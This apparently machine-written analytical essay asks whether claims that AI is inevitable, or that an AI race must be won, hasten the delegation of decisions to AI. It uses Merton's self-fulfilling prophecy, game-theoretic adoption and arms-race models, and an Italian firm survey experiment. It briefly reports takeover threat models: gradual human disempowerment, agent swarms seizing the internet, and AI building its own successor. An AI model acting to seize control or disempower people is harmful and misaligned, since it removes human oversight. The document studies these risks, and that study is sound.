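# Do claims that AI is inevitable, or that a race must be won, speed up the handover of decisions to AI?

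## The claim that forecasts of AI takeover help bring it about

Company founders, politicians and researchers say that AI will take over most work whatever anyone does, that it is too late to stop it, or that a rival country will develop it first if their own country hesitates. Such forecasts may help bring about what they predict, since managers, officials and voters can hear them and act on them. A manager might hand work to an AI system early because she has heard that everyone else soon will, or a legislator might drop a bill because he has heard that no law can help. In either case, the forecast would be part of the cause of the outcome. How often this happens, if it happens at all, is hard to establish, because managers and legislators also respond to what AI systems can do.

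*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) makes one of the strongest claims of inevitability: "Autonomous agents that fully substitute for human labor will inevitably be created". Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, published the essay on its website on October 6, 2025. Altman (2025), the head of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, a blog post of June 10, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." (The event horizon of a black hole is the boundary from behind which nothing returns.) On September 13, 2026, President Donald Trump rejected calls from the heads of AI companies for slower development, saying "whoever wins AI wins", by which he meant above all winning against China (Yeni Şafak, *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'*).

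Barnett and colleagues make an inevitability claim, a public statement that AI will take over some function whatever anyone chooses. Altman's sentence is a point-of-no-return claim, a public statement that after some near date or event it will be too late to stop the change or join it on good terms. Trump's remark is a race framing, in which the speaker describes AI as a contest that a named rival will win if we slow down.

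People often combine the claim that AI is inevitable with the claim that a race must be won. Barnett and colleagues do so when they add that any nation that declines AI will fall far behind the rest. But neither claim implies the other, and in one respect they conflict. Trump's remark makes sense only if the result is still open, since there is no point in urging a country to win a race whose winner is already fixed. A race can also be avoidable. *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026), written for The Conversation by a scholar of international relations, argues that slower progress in the United States would slow China down too. If that is right, the leading country has some control over the pace of the race. An outcome can also be certain without any rivalry. A firm with no competitors would still replace its clerks once software did the same work for less, and someone could call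 that inevitable.

Forecasts that set a date do not always treat the outcome as certain or push towards faster adoption. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, puts the chance at 60% or more that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor with no human involvement, and writes that if this happens "we will cross a Rubicon". In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that within six to twelve months swarms of AI agents could be capable of seizing control of the internet if companies did not put more work into safeguards. Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, reports that he was arguing for the industry to slow down. Even Altman softens his opening line further down, where he writes that the singularity "happens bit by bit" and asks society to start deciding on the limits within which people may use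 AI.

### Delegation, in a firm and in a state

These statements might hasten delegation, which means handing a task or decision that people performed to an AI system, with less human involvement than before. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) lists securities trading among the choices that people have already passed in part to algorithms. Traders once decided on each order. At a firm that has automated its trading desk, people choose the strategy and the limits, and software places the orders. If a trader consults a program's forecast but still makes the decision herself, the firm has bought a tool but may not have delegated anything.

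In predictive policing, police forces used software that forecasts where crimes will happen to help decide where to send officers, a judgement officers had previously made themselves. According to *AI Narrative Breakdown* (Rehak, 2025), the practice assumed that crime can be predicted by location in much the same way as earthquakes. In some cases fewer than one forecast in a hundred was accurate, and in others the software pointed disproportionately to Black neighbourhoods. The police had therefore delegated part of the decision before the software had been shown to work. Rehak does not attribute this to claims that AI is inevitable, and a mistaken belief about what the software could do is enough to explain it.

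Rehak also objects to saying that AI systems "decide" things. He argues that their purposes come from outside the systems, and that talk of machine agency draws attention away from the organisations that buy and deploy them. The definition of delegation still holds, because it requires only that people decide less, and a police chief who follows the software's map is still accountable for following it.

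Kulveit and colleagues worry that acts of delegation to AI, each of which may be sensible, could together lead to a permanent loss of human influence, even if no AI system ever seized power and each did what its owner asked. On their account, economies and states serve people tolerably well partly because they need them. People vote and choose what to buy, but they also supply labour, taxes and soldiers. Labour receives around 60% of US output, and soldiers can refuse orders. If AI systems become better and faster at making decisions, firms that insist on strict human oversight and states that rely on people for defence or administration will fall behind those that do not. So firms and states delegate, and as they do so they need people less and have less reason to look after them. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, and can be less responsive to their citizens,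 as a partial precedent. People whose labour nobody buys also have less to spend, and so less influence over what the economy produces.

In this argument, competition drives delegation whether or not anyone has forecast it, so competition is the obvious rival explanation whenever delegation follows a forecast. Expectations matter in one part of the argument, which Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment". Firms and workers who expect machines to take over a task stop investing in the human skill and invest in AI instead, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes the machines more necessary. This loop is plausible, but Kulveit and colleagues do not measure it.

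Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that speeds the process up. He argues that people will interpret what is coming and fight over it, and that the mere expectation of a technological threshold may disrupt society before any machine reaches it. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, but they doubt it. Jedlička's evidence against them is mostly historical analogy, which he calls heuristic. Still, he has a point, and any account of how expectations might hasten delegation must allow that they could also hinder it.

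### Merton's bank

The general idea is older than AI. The American sociologist Merton named it in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), which gives the example of the Last National Bank, a flourishing institution in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent. Depositors who believe it withdraw their money, and the lengthening queues alarm other depositors. Because the bank has lent out much of what it took in, it cannot pay everyone at once, and it fails. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a chapter in an Oxford handbook of sociology, notes that the story is a "parable", although hundreds of real American banks failed in those years.

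Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a belief that is at first "a false definition of the situation" and that evokes new behaviour which makes it come true. Predictions about people can change what those people do, whereas predicting the return of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit. One of Merton's examples comes close to the race framing of AI. The representatives of two nations believe that war between them is "inevitable", each side answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, the stocks of arms grow, and the expectation of war helps to cause it.

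A self-fulfilling prophecy differs from a correct forecast because the belief behind it is false at first. If the bank had been insolvent all along, the rumour would have been accurate, and the run would at most have determined the day of the collapse. Afterwards the two cases look alike, because the bank has closed in both. Merton remarks that the prophet will cite the course of events as proof that he was right from the beginning. Telling the cases apart requires knowing what would have happened if nobody had spread the rumour.

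Merton could make something like that comparison for one real case. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the ground that they were strikebreakers. Thousands of the excluded workers, unemployed after the First World War, then did take strikers' jobs. In industries where the unions later admitted them, Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared. This is good evidence that exclusion caused the strikebreaking, but weaker evidence about the role of the belief, because the unions changed their conduct and may have done so for reasons unrelated to anyone's opinion of Black workers.

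The condition that the belief must start out false is hard to apply to AI, because nobody can yet check a forecast of full automation. A workable test is whether the belief was false or unsupported when people first held it. The first part of an inevitability claim is that AI will take over some function, and the second is that this will happen whatever anyone chooses. If AI takes over bookkeeping because enough firms believed it would, the first part comes true even though the second was false, since the outcome depended on the firms' choices.

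Barnett and colleagues use the history of invention to defend the second part. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886, and there are many similar cases. These cases are decent evidence that inventions tend to arrive once their prerequisites exist, but much weaker evidence about when a hospital or a ministry will hand decisions to an invention that already exists. Jedlička describes this gap with an image from a book on war and technology, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. Barnett and colleagues also concede that bans and barriers can delay a technology. A reader can therefore accept everything they say about the long run and still think that statements like theirs speed up the handover.

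Their essay ends with a recruiting pitch: "Want to help accelerate the inevitable? We're hiring software engineers." Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, reads the whole piece as advice to join what you cannot beat. The same words can serve as both a sales pitch and a self-fulfilling prophecy, but a pitch succeeds when a particular listener buys or signs up, whether or not the general prediction ever comes true. A prophecy can fulfil itself even against the wishes of the person who makes it. The seller's interest does not make the forecast false, but it is a reason to look for support from elsewhere. Listeners who recognise the pitch may discount it, in which case it has no effect.

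### From statement to effect

For a forecast to bring about delegation, four steps must happen in order, and any of them can fail. Someone makes the forecast. A listener comes to believe it, or believes it more firmly, and acts on that belief. The action then changes other people's situation, giving them a reason to believe the forecast and act on it too.

Suppose the owner of a bookkeeping firm reads that AI will do all bookkeeping by 2028. The forecast may not change her beliefs, because she already expected this or because she thinks it is nonsense. Fortune (2025) describes a heated debate on social media over Altman's event horizon, so at least some of his readers were not simply persuaded. If she does believe the forecast, it is not obvious what she should do, because the prospect of good software in 2028 is as much a reason to wait as to buy this year's. Her choice may depend on her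 belief threshold, the share of other firms that she must expect to act before she acts too.

If she does buy, her purchase can affect her rivals by changing their actual situation or by changing what they expect. In Merton's bank run, the two effects occurred together, since every withdrawal took cash out of the bank and the sight of each person in the queue frightened the next depositor. With delegation, they can occur separately. If the software cuts the owner's costs, she can undercut her rivals, who then have a real problem. If it works badly, it puts no such pressure on them, but they may see the purchase, take it as a sign of where the trade is going, and buy as well.

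People who believe a forecast of AI takeover may respond with preemptive delegation, handing decisions to AI before it has proved itself because they expect others to do so. They may also respond with resignation, and stop opposing or regulating the change because they expect opposition to fail. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, thinks resignation is already widespread. She told a Carnegie Council podcast that people have come to see AI as something like the weather, and that policymakers especially feel they can only deal with its consequences. Dignum follows AI policy closely, but this is her impression and she offers no data on how common resignation is.

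The remaining response is backlash, opposition that grows because someone presents the change as unavoidable or threatening. In a footnote, Merton mentions the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour in a way that stops it from coming true. People who issue sincere warnings hope for this effect. Jedlička adds a psychological mechanism called reactance, in which people who feel that someone is taking a freedom from them try to win it back. He points to hunger strikes against AI development and to the American screenwriters who demanded rules on its use in 2023. But these people were resisting AI itself, and he does not show that talk of inevitability provoked them. Because backlash works against the other two responses, a forecast could also strongly affect different groups but hardly change the total amount of delegation.

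Delegation that follows a forecast is therefore weak evidence that the forecast caused it. The test is whether the forecast changes behaviour beyond what the facts it reports would have changed on their own. Two bookkeepers might receive the same figures on the software's price, its error rate and the number of competitors already using it, while only one also hears that AI will take over the trade whatever anyone does. If she delegates sooner, the difference is the effect of the forecast. If both buy the software in the same month, the figures were enough to prompt the decision. The same comparison works for resignation, with two legislators considering a bill.

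Race framings make the test harder to apply, because "our rival is ahead" is itself a factual claim. If the rival really is ahead, a government that speeds up after hearing this may be responding to the rival's lead, and would have done the same after reading an intelligence report that stated only the facts. The framing has its own effect only to the extent that the government speeds up more than it would have after reading that report, for example because the speaker exaggerated the lead or left out the possibility that both sides might slow down.

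Facts can also result from earlier forecasts. Suppose one firm's owner delegates decisions to AI because of a prediction, and this happens to let the firm cut its prices. The owner of a second firm then delegates because of those prices. A researcher who studied only the second owner would correctly conclude that she was reacting to the prices and not to a prediction. To find the prediction's effect, the researcher would also have to ask the first owner what he would have done without it.

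## Models of when a forecast changes what firms, opponents and states do

One firm's decision to delegate work to AI gives a second firm a reason to delegate only if it increases what the second firm gains by delegating. In a simple game, a firm can hand a task to AI now or wait until the software has been shown to work. If it delegates now, it bears a cost c for the errors and repairs that untested software brings. If it waits, it avoids that cost but loses customers to rivals that have delegated. Let x be the share of rivals that the firm expects to delegate, and k its loss if it waits while every rival delegates. Waiting then costs kx, so the firm gains kx − c by delegating now instead of waiting.

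Suppose k is 10 and c is 4, in any unit of money. The firm's belief threshold is c/k, or 0.4, because at that share the two costs are equal. An owner who expects 30% of her rivals to delegate would lose 1 by joining them, so she waits. If a headline persuades her that half of them will, she would gain 1 by joining, so she delegates, even though the software and its price haven't changed. Raising her estimate from 10% to 30% would not have changed her decision, and neither would raising it from 50% to 90%, because she would already have delegated at 50%. A mildly persuasive forecast can therefore have a large effect on behaviour if it reaches people near their thresholds, even though a very persuasive one may have none.

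In this game the firms' actions are strategic complements, meaning that delegation becomes more attractive to each firm the more others do it. If all firms are alike, there are two stable outcomes. A firm that expects all the others to delegate is 6 better off delegating than waiting, while a firm that expects them all to wait is 4 worse off if it delegates. Either expectation comes true once everyone holds it. If all wait, nobody loses anything, but if all delegate, each firm loses 4. Firms' shared expectations could therefore lead them to an outcome that is worse for all of them, much as happened to Merton's depositors. This comparison assumes that early delegation protects a firm against loss but brings no profit.

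A forecast can also contain information about the software. If the owner learns that the software makes half as many errors as she thought, c might fall to 2 and her threshold to 0.2, and she would delegate without changing her mind about her rivals. A claim that everyone will soon delegate, with no information about the software, affects her decision only by changing x.

### Many firms with different costs

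Real firms differ, so a forecast that leads one firm to delegate will leave another's decision unchanged. Suppose costs are spread evenly from −2 to 18, where a negative cost means that the software pays for itself at once. With k still at 10, a firm delegates if its own cost is below 10x, so the share of firms that delegate is 0.1 + 0.5x. A tenth of firms would delegate even if they expected no others to, and every additional ten points of expected adoption add five points of actual adoption. Expected and actual adoption match only at 20%.

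Suppose an investor announces that half of all firms will delegate this year, and everyone believes him. The share that delegates is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 35%. The forecast raises adoption by 15 points but still proves wrong. If firms expect 35% the following year, 27.5% delegate, and the share keeps falling towards 20%.

A lasting push has a larger effect. If a permanent price cut brings in an extra 10% of firms, their example brings in another 5%, those bring in 2.5%, and so on, for a total of 20 points. In general, if each extra point of expected adoption produces b points of actual adoption, the responses of other firms multiply the push by 1 + b + b² + ..., which equals 1/(1 − b). The push is doubled when b is 0.5 and multiplied by five when b is 0.8. Talk could act as a lasting push only if it kept firms permanently mistaken. In the example, publicity that always made adoption look 20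 points higher than it was would hold actual adoption at 40% while firms believed it was 60%.

Adoption falls back to 20% only if firms can undo their adoption of AI, and many cannot, or can do so only at great expense. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026), which models firms that replace workers with AI, describes automation decisions as largely irreversible, with large sunk costs. If the firms that acted on the investor's forecast have dismissed staff whom they cannot rehire, adoption stays at 35% even after everyone has stopped believing him. Brief excitement about a forecast can therefore raise adoption permanently, even though it could never have raised it to the 50% he predicted.

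A forecast can create its own outcome only if b exceeds one somewhere. On a graph of actual adoption against expected adoption, an expectation confirms itself where the curve crosses the diagonal, the line on which the two are equal. The crossing is stable if the curve is flatter than the diagonal there. Just past a stable crossing, the curve lies below the diagonal. To reach a second stable crossing, it must first climb back above the diagonal, so its slope, b, must exceed one along the way.

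This happens when many firms have similar costs. Suppose a tenth of firms always delegate, a tenth never do, and the remaining 80% have costs spread evenly between 3 and 5. Actual adoption then rises from 10% to 90% as expected adoption rises from 30% to 50%, a slope of 4. Adoption can settle at 10% or 90%, with a tipping point near 37%. If a forecast raises expectations from 10% to 35%, only 30% of firms delegate, and adoption falls back to 10% the next year. If it raises them to 40%, half of all firms delegate, and 90% do the next year. The 40% forecast meets Merton's definition because the belief was false when firms first held it.

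The slope equals k multiplied by the share of firms whose costs fall within a band one unit wide around the tipping point. When k is 10, the slope exceeds one only if more than a tenth of all firms fall within that band. Small bookkeeping firms that buy the same package might meet that condition, but a whole economy that includes hospitals, shipyards and law firms seems less likely to. Theory cannot determine the slope, but experiments in which researchers tell some managers about their competitors' plans can begin to estimate it.

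### Opponents, and what a deadline adds

The same arithmetic applies to people who might resist delegation. Consider a legislator who could sponsor a bill that requires a human decision on every welfare claim. She values the time and donor goodwill she would lose by sponsoring it at 4, and the credit she would get from voters if it passed at 10. She therefore sponsors the bill if she thinks its chance of passing is above 40%. A speech claiming that no law can hold AI back might lower her estimate from 50% to 30%, and she would drop the bill. If each sponsor improves the bill's chances, her withdrawal also gives her colleagues a reason to withdraw, and the withdrawals can spread as they did in the bank run.

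Governments can benefit from manipulating expectations. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012) describes a model by Edmond (2008) in which citizens can overthrow a dictator if enough of them revolt together. The dictator can improve his chances of survival without becoming more popular by jamming the signals citizens use to judge whether a revolt would succeed.

The legislator's case assumes that only those who took part get the credit. If she cares only about whether the bill passes, she has little reason to support it when it is almost certain to pass or hopeless, because her support is unlikely to change the result. A claim of inevitability might then rouse an overconfident movement, because supporters who had thought the bill would pass without them would learn that it was in danger. Backlash of this kind does not require anger at the speaker.

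A claim that there is a point of no return adds a date, which for firms mainly changes k, the loss from being last. Suppose a firm that waits can catch up within a year, so k is only 3. Even if all its rivals delegate, it loses less by waiting than the 4 it would lose by acting early, so no forecast about rivals will change its decision. If the owner comes to believe that latecomers can never catch up, k returns to 10 and her threshold to 0.4. She still waits if she expects 30% of her rivals to delegate, but she delegates if she expects half of them to. It takes both beliefs to change her decision because the game multiplies k by x, the share of rivals who delegate. This may be part of the reason why people so often claim both that rivals are about to delegate and that latecomers will never catch up.

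Firms can also use a widely known date to judge when others are likely to act, so many may act together. But an owner who believes she has already missed the deadline can no longer avoid the loss by hurrying, so she may as well wait for better software.

A coming deadline gives opponents a reason to act now, because they can no longer let others start and join later. But it also leaves them less time to organise, which lowers their chance of success. If that chance falls below 40%, the legislator in the example gives up sooner than she would have without a date. Once people believe the deadline has passed, that belief only discourages them. In the model, a campaigner who says that two years are left and a founder who says that the moment has gone have opposite effects on the people who believe them, even though the two may agree on nearly all the facts.

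### When delegating pays whatever rivals do

All this assumes that a firm would rather wait if it expected no rival to delegate. If delegating is profitable even then, expectations about rivals can't change the firm's decision. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas derive such a case from a model in which several identical firms each choose what share of their tasks to automate. Automating a task saves the difference between the wage and the cost of the AI, but each further task is harder to integrate. Workers who lose their jobs spend less, which reduces the whole sector's revenue. Because the firms share that revenue equally, a firm that automates bears only a fraction of the loss it causes.

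In one of their examples, the wage is 1 and AI costs 0.30 per task, so automating a task saves 0.70. Displaced workers recover 30% of their pay, and workers spend half their income on the sector's product, so each automated task reduces demand by 0.35. Seven firms share that loss, so the firm that automates bears only 0.05 of it. Each firm automates 65% of its tasks, although their joint profit would be highest at 35%. Owners and workers are both worse off than they would be at 35%.

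Automating 65% is the best choice for each firm whether its rivals automate everything or nothing. Rivals' automation shrinks the market, but this hurts the firm by the same amount whether or not it follows, so it has no reason to follow. Firms are often said to adopt AI because they would suffer if others adopted it first, but that argument works only if adoption would relieve the harm. It did in the simple game, where a firm that delegated escaped the loss kx.

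Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that a promise among firms to hold back would be cheap talk, meaning that it would bind nobody. They contrast this with coordination failures, in which firms could do better simply by agreeing on what to expect. For the same reason, claims of inevitability have no effect in their model. An owner who believes that all her rivals will automate still automates 65% of her tasks. A warning about the harm would not stop her either, because the model already assumes that every firm has perfect foresight. In their analysis, only a tax on automated tasks fully corrects the excess automation.

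This result depends on how the model treats rivals. Their automation subtracts a fixed amount from each firm's profit but doesn't change what the firm gains by automating further. The firms also choose once, at the same time, and know exactly how much AI will save them. A firm that didn't know could still respond to a forecast about the technology itself. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let automation push wages down, expectations about rivals begin to matter. A firm that expects mass automation should also expect lower wages, which is a reason to automate less.

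Ziekenoppasser-Powell (2026), in *Adopt or Be Undercut*, makes a broader argument about competitive pressure. Directors of listed companies have a duty to deliver economic efficiency, and as their peers use AI to cut costs, they have to match a lower benchmark. Firms that do not adopt AI eventually leave the market. Ziekenoppasser-Powell calls this outcome a "conditional equilibrium" that holds under specified conditions, which is a weaker claim than the "structural inevitability" in the subtitle. Forecasts also affect the two pressures differently. The duty to be efficient applies even to a director with no rivals, whereas the benchmark depends on how many peers have cut their costs. A director who expects peers to cut costs may move early, so belief thresholds matter for the second pressure.

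Competition can also make AI less attractive to adopt as more firms adopt it. The working paper *AI Adoption in a Competitive Market* (Gans, 2022) treats AI as a tool for predicting demand. A firm without the tool must set its output before it knows whether demand will be high or low, while a firm with it can produce more when the price will be high and less when it will be low. The tool is valuable because prices vary, but prices vary less as more firms adjust their output this way, so the tool is worth less to the next buyer.

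In Gans's numerical example, demand is either low or high. If the two are equally likely, a firm gains 0.0625 from the tool when no other firm has adopted it, but only about 0.028 when all the others have. If the tool costs 0.04, adoption stops once half the firms have it, and an owner who believes a forecast that all her rivals will adopt it should not buy it. The forecast would therefore discourage purchases, a small example of what Merton called a suicidal prophecy.

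Firms that do not adopt do not necessarily lose either. If output depends only weakly on labour, the input that these firms can vary quickly, adopters produce less on average, the price rises, and non-adopters earn more. If output depends strongly on labour, non-adopters lose, and Gans infers that every firm will then adopt as long as the first one finds it worthwhile. His own example counts against this inference. It lies exactly on the boundary between the two cases, which his proof covers, and the gain from adopting still falls by more than half as adoption spreads. The proof concludes that firms have a stronger reason to adopt because non-adopters are harmed, but it omits the step that the automation model shows to be necessary.

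These papers disagree partly about what AI is. A better forecast of demand is worth less once every firm has it, but an AI system that does a bookkeeper's work at a third of the cost stays valuable to a firm even when its rivals have it too. Gans acknowledges that competitive pressure to adopt AI grows as it affects more of what a firm does. His model is therefore a poor guide to how AI might replace whole occupations, but it gives good reason not to assume that pressure from rivals spreads every kind of AI.

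### States that would rather not race

The simple game also applies to two states that could both slow their development of AI. Each state now faces one rival instead of many, so the probability p that the rival races replaces the share x. If both hold back, neither loses anything. A state that races loses 4 because hurried systems are dangerous, and a state that holds back while the other races loses 10. Each state therefore does best when both hold back and worst when it alone does. A leader who thinks there is a 30% chance that the rival is racing will hold back, but will race if a speech persuades him that the chance is 50%.

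Political scientists call a version of this problem the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* connects it with the "spiral model", in which states that want only security arm against each other's precautions and can still end up in competition and at war. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, argues that states are more likely to escape the dilemma if being exploited does them little harm, exploiting others gains them little, and each side expects the other to cooperate. It also helps if defence has the advantage over attack and if each side can tell the other's defensive preparations from offensive ones.

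AI does badly on the last point because the same model can serve many purposes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that states cannot count AI as they count planes or missiles, so different parties are likely to judge its effect on the balance of power differently. When leaders cannot count, p depends more on what people tell them, and a speech can change it more.

Whether a forecast about its rival changes a state's decision depends on g, the prize for racing alone. A state that races while the other holds back receives g − 4. Racing is better than restraint against a rival that races. If g is above 4, racing is also better against a rival that holds back, so the state should race whatever it expects the rival to do. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and no assurance about the rival can help. If g is below 4, the states are in a trust dilemma, where restraint is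 best for each as long as it trusts the other to hold back.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country's security is its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so slowing down reduces a country's security by the same amount whatever the rival does. This result depends on the formula counting only relative capability and leaving out any direct harm from losing control of the technology. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) includes that harm, along with the gap between the two states, the size of the winner's advantage and uncertainty about the technology. It then calculates how large the harm must be before pausing serves a state's own interest. The dispute therefore depends on whether the winner of a hurried race could safely benefit from winning, which no one has yet been able to observe.

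Telling a leader that a race is unavoidable because the rival is already racing can cause a race only in a trust dilemma, where the race was avoidable. In a prisoner's dilemma, he would have raced anyway. But a race framing may also be about the prize, g. Trump's "whoever wins AI wins" is mainly a claim of this kind. A leader who comes to believe that g is 6 rather than 0 will race even if he is sure that his rival would hold back.

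### A public message that provokes both sides

Baliga and Sjöström study what a third person can achieve by speaking publicly when two leaders each choose between a hawkish and a dovish action, which here can stand for racing and holding back. The payoffs are those just described, except that only the leader knows how much racing lowers their own payoff. A few leaders would race whatever they expected the other to do, a few would never race, and the rest would decide based on what they expected the other to do. Actions are complements if k, the loss from holding back while the other races, is greater than g.

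Let k be 10 and g be 2, and let each leader's cost c be uniformly distributed between 0 and 12. A leader gains g − c + (k − g)p by racing, where p is the probability he assigns to the other side racing. Without messages there is one equilibrium, in which a leader races if his cost is below 6, so each side races half the time. The slope is two thirds, meaning that when p rises by one percentage point, a leader's own chance of racing rises by only two thirds of a point, so a baseless forecast could not sustain itself in this example.

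The model can be extended by adding a provocateur in one country. Everybody knows that he wants his own leader to race and the rival to hold back. He can only speak, but he knows his leader's cost, which the rival does not. In equilibrium he speaks out only when his leader would otherwise hold back but would race if he feared the rival enough. In the example, this applies to leaders with costs between about 6.9 and 8.7. The rival hears the message, infers that the home leader is about to race, and races too unless his own cost is above 10. The home leader expects this reaction, so he races. The provocateur thus gets his leader to race by alarming the rival, without telling his leader anything new.

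His silence also does damage, because the rival learns from it that the home leader is not one of the waverers, who would have held back if there had been no provocateur. With these numbers, his presence raises the chance that the home leader races from 50% to about 72%, and the rival's from 50% to about 65%. The chance that both hold back falls from 25% to about 11%. Every type of leader on both sides, including the most hawkish, would be better off without him. Baliga and Sjöström's opening example is Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in September 2000, which helped to set off the Second Intifada.

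If g is greater than k, actions are strategic substitutes, and each leader has less reason to race the more he expects the other to. A provocateur is then powerless, since anything that alarmed the rival would make his own leader back down. A pacifist, however, gains influence. His peace rally signals that his leader will yield, which makes the rival more aggressive, and the leader then yields. The rally makes one side more dovish and the other more hawkish, so its effect on peace is unclear. Baliga and Sjöström compare strategic complements to the spiral of fear before the First World War, and strategic substitutes to the failure of deterrence that emboldened Hitler. Their results still hold when there is a little doubt about whether actions are complements or substitutes, but not when there is a lot.

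Applied to AI, the model implies that the effect of a claim about the race depends on the speaker as well as the content. A columnist who repeats that China is ahead reveals nothing about what the American president will do, so in the model his column has no effect. The head of a company who is known to talk with the president might reveal something. A claim by a speaker who does not know his own leader's intentions can also have the wrong effect, because the rival may start racing while the home leader continues to hold back. In earlier work, Baliga and Sjöström found that leaders themselves can reduce conflict by exchanging messages when actions are complements and no provocateur is present.

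In a harder case, one state may soon gain a decisive advantage, and its rival cannot tell whether the leading state would exploit it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models this as a signalling game in which the leading state's payoff from exploiting the advantage depends partly on the signal it sent beforehand. The rival has more reason to believe a reassurance if the leading state would lose something by breaking it than if it is only a speech.

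### Knowing how close the rival is

Race framings often include a claim about the size of the gap between rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how knowing this gap affects safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus its safety level. Enmity measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (indifferent) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

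When all capabilities are public, the strongest team wins, and it sets its safety at its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between them, up to a maximum of 1. At that level, the second team no longer gains by taking more risk to overtake it. With a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20%. If both teams came to believe that the lead was only 0.2, safety would fall to 0.4 and the chance of disaster would rise to 60%. The same would happen if the lead stayed at 0.4 but enmity rose to 1 because the teams came to regard each other's victory as a catastrophe. In this model, exaggerating how close a rival is can therefore raise the risk as much as demonising it, even if the claims are false, as long as the teams believe them.

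Armstrong and colleagues also compare the chance of disaster when teams know more or less about capabilities. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1.5, their formulas give a 25% chance if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, 50% if each team knows only its own, and about 52% if everyone knows every team's capability. Teams gamble when they know they are weak, and match each other's risks when they know they are close. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and capability also counts for little. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities up to 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if everyone knows every team's, but ignorance is still safest, at 50%.

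*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two opposing effects of information about rivals. States may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and compete harder. Accurate intelligence could therefore ease a race that rumours of a narrow gap had intensified, and states have in the past begun arms programmes against rivals they had misjudged. In the model, races are also usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of victory.

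These models describe how carefully teams build a dangerous technology, which bears on delegation only when cutting safety means putting a system to work before anyone has tested it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* is more directly relevant because it models when states deploy a technology before they have learned to limit its risks. In its model, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state does not use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Under those conditions, telling a government that it is behind would not by itself make it deploy early, though it might lead the government to spend more on catching up.

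## Field experiments on firms and managers

In the models, a forecast about rivals speeds up delegation only if firms adopt more AI when they expect more rivals to adopt it. Economists cannot tell whether firms do this just by observing which ones adopt AI. Two bookkeeping firms may buy the same software in the same month because one copied the other, or because the price fell for both. Economists can separate these explanations with an information treatment, in which they give a fact about competitors to a randomly chosen half of a sample of firms and then ask every firm about its plans. Because the half is chosen at random, a difference in plans between the two groups that is too large to be a coincidence must come from hearing the fact.

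### Italy: rivals' use of AI and robots

*The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025) reports such an experiment, which was part of the Bank of Italy's annual survey of firms with at least 20 employees. About 3,080 firms answered the relevant questions between February and May 2025. Each firm first guessed what share of similar-sized firms in its sector used AI or robots. Half then read the actual share, which the researchers had calculated from the previous year's survey. All the firms then estimated how many competitors would use these technologies by 2027, and said whether they intended to use predictive AI, generative AI or robots themselves by then.

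Most firms had guessed far too low. Among those that did not receive the figure, the average guess was 24.6 percentage points below it. Reading the figure raised the share of competitors that firms expected to use AI or robots by 2027 from 19.3% to 27.4%. It also raised the proportion of firms that intended to use robots by 6.7 points, from 37.6% to 44.3%. Plans for AI hardly changed. The proportion of firms that intended to use predictive AI was 2.1 points higher, and the proportion for generative AI was 0.2 points lower, but chance could easily account for both differences.

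The AI estimates are too imprecise to rule out an effect. Their 90% confidence intervals reach 7.4 points for predictive AI and 5.1 for generative AI, so AI plans may have risen almost as much as robot plans.

The robotics result is not secure either. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time, and a strict correction for testing three technologies would require less than 1.7%. According to the trial's public registry entry, *An Experiment on AI Adoption* (Cullen, 2025), the team registered the trial only after collecting and analysing these answers, so the entry cannot show which comparisons they had planned. Robot plans rose by 11.2 points among the firms likely to have guessed furthest below the truth and by only 3.4 points among the rest, which gives the result some support, although this difference could also be due to chance.

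About 95% of the firms could go back and change their first guess after reading the figure. Some apparently did, because the informed firms' guesses were more accurate than the others'. Cullen and colleagues therefore replaced the guesses with estimates based on each firm's characteristics. This doesn't affect the simple comparison of plans, but it makes every result that depends on how wrong a firm's first guess was less precise.

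Cullen and colleagues estimate a slope, the change in a firm's own plans for each extra percentage point of adoption it expects from competitors. Suppose two firms both guess that 20% of their competitors use AI or robots when the true figure is 40%. One of them reads the true figure and then expects 10 points more adoption by 2027 than the other does. If firms like it are also 7 points more likely to plan to use robots, the slope is 0.7. Averaging over firms with errors of every size, the study estimates a slope of 0.704 for robots and finds no significant slope for AI.

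### Twelve countries, and AI alone

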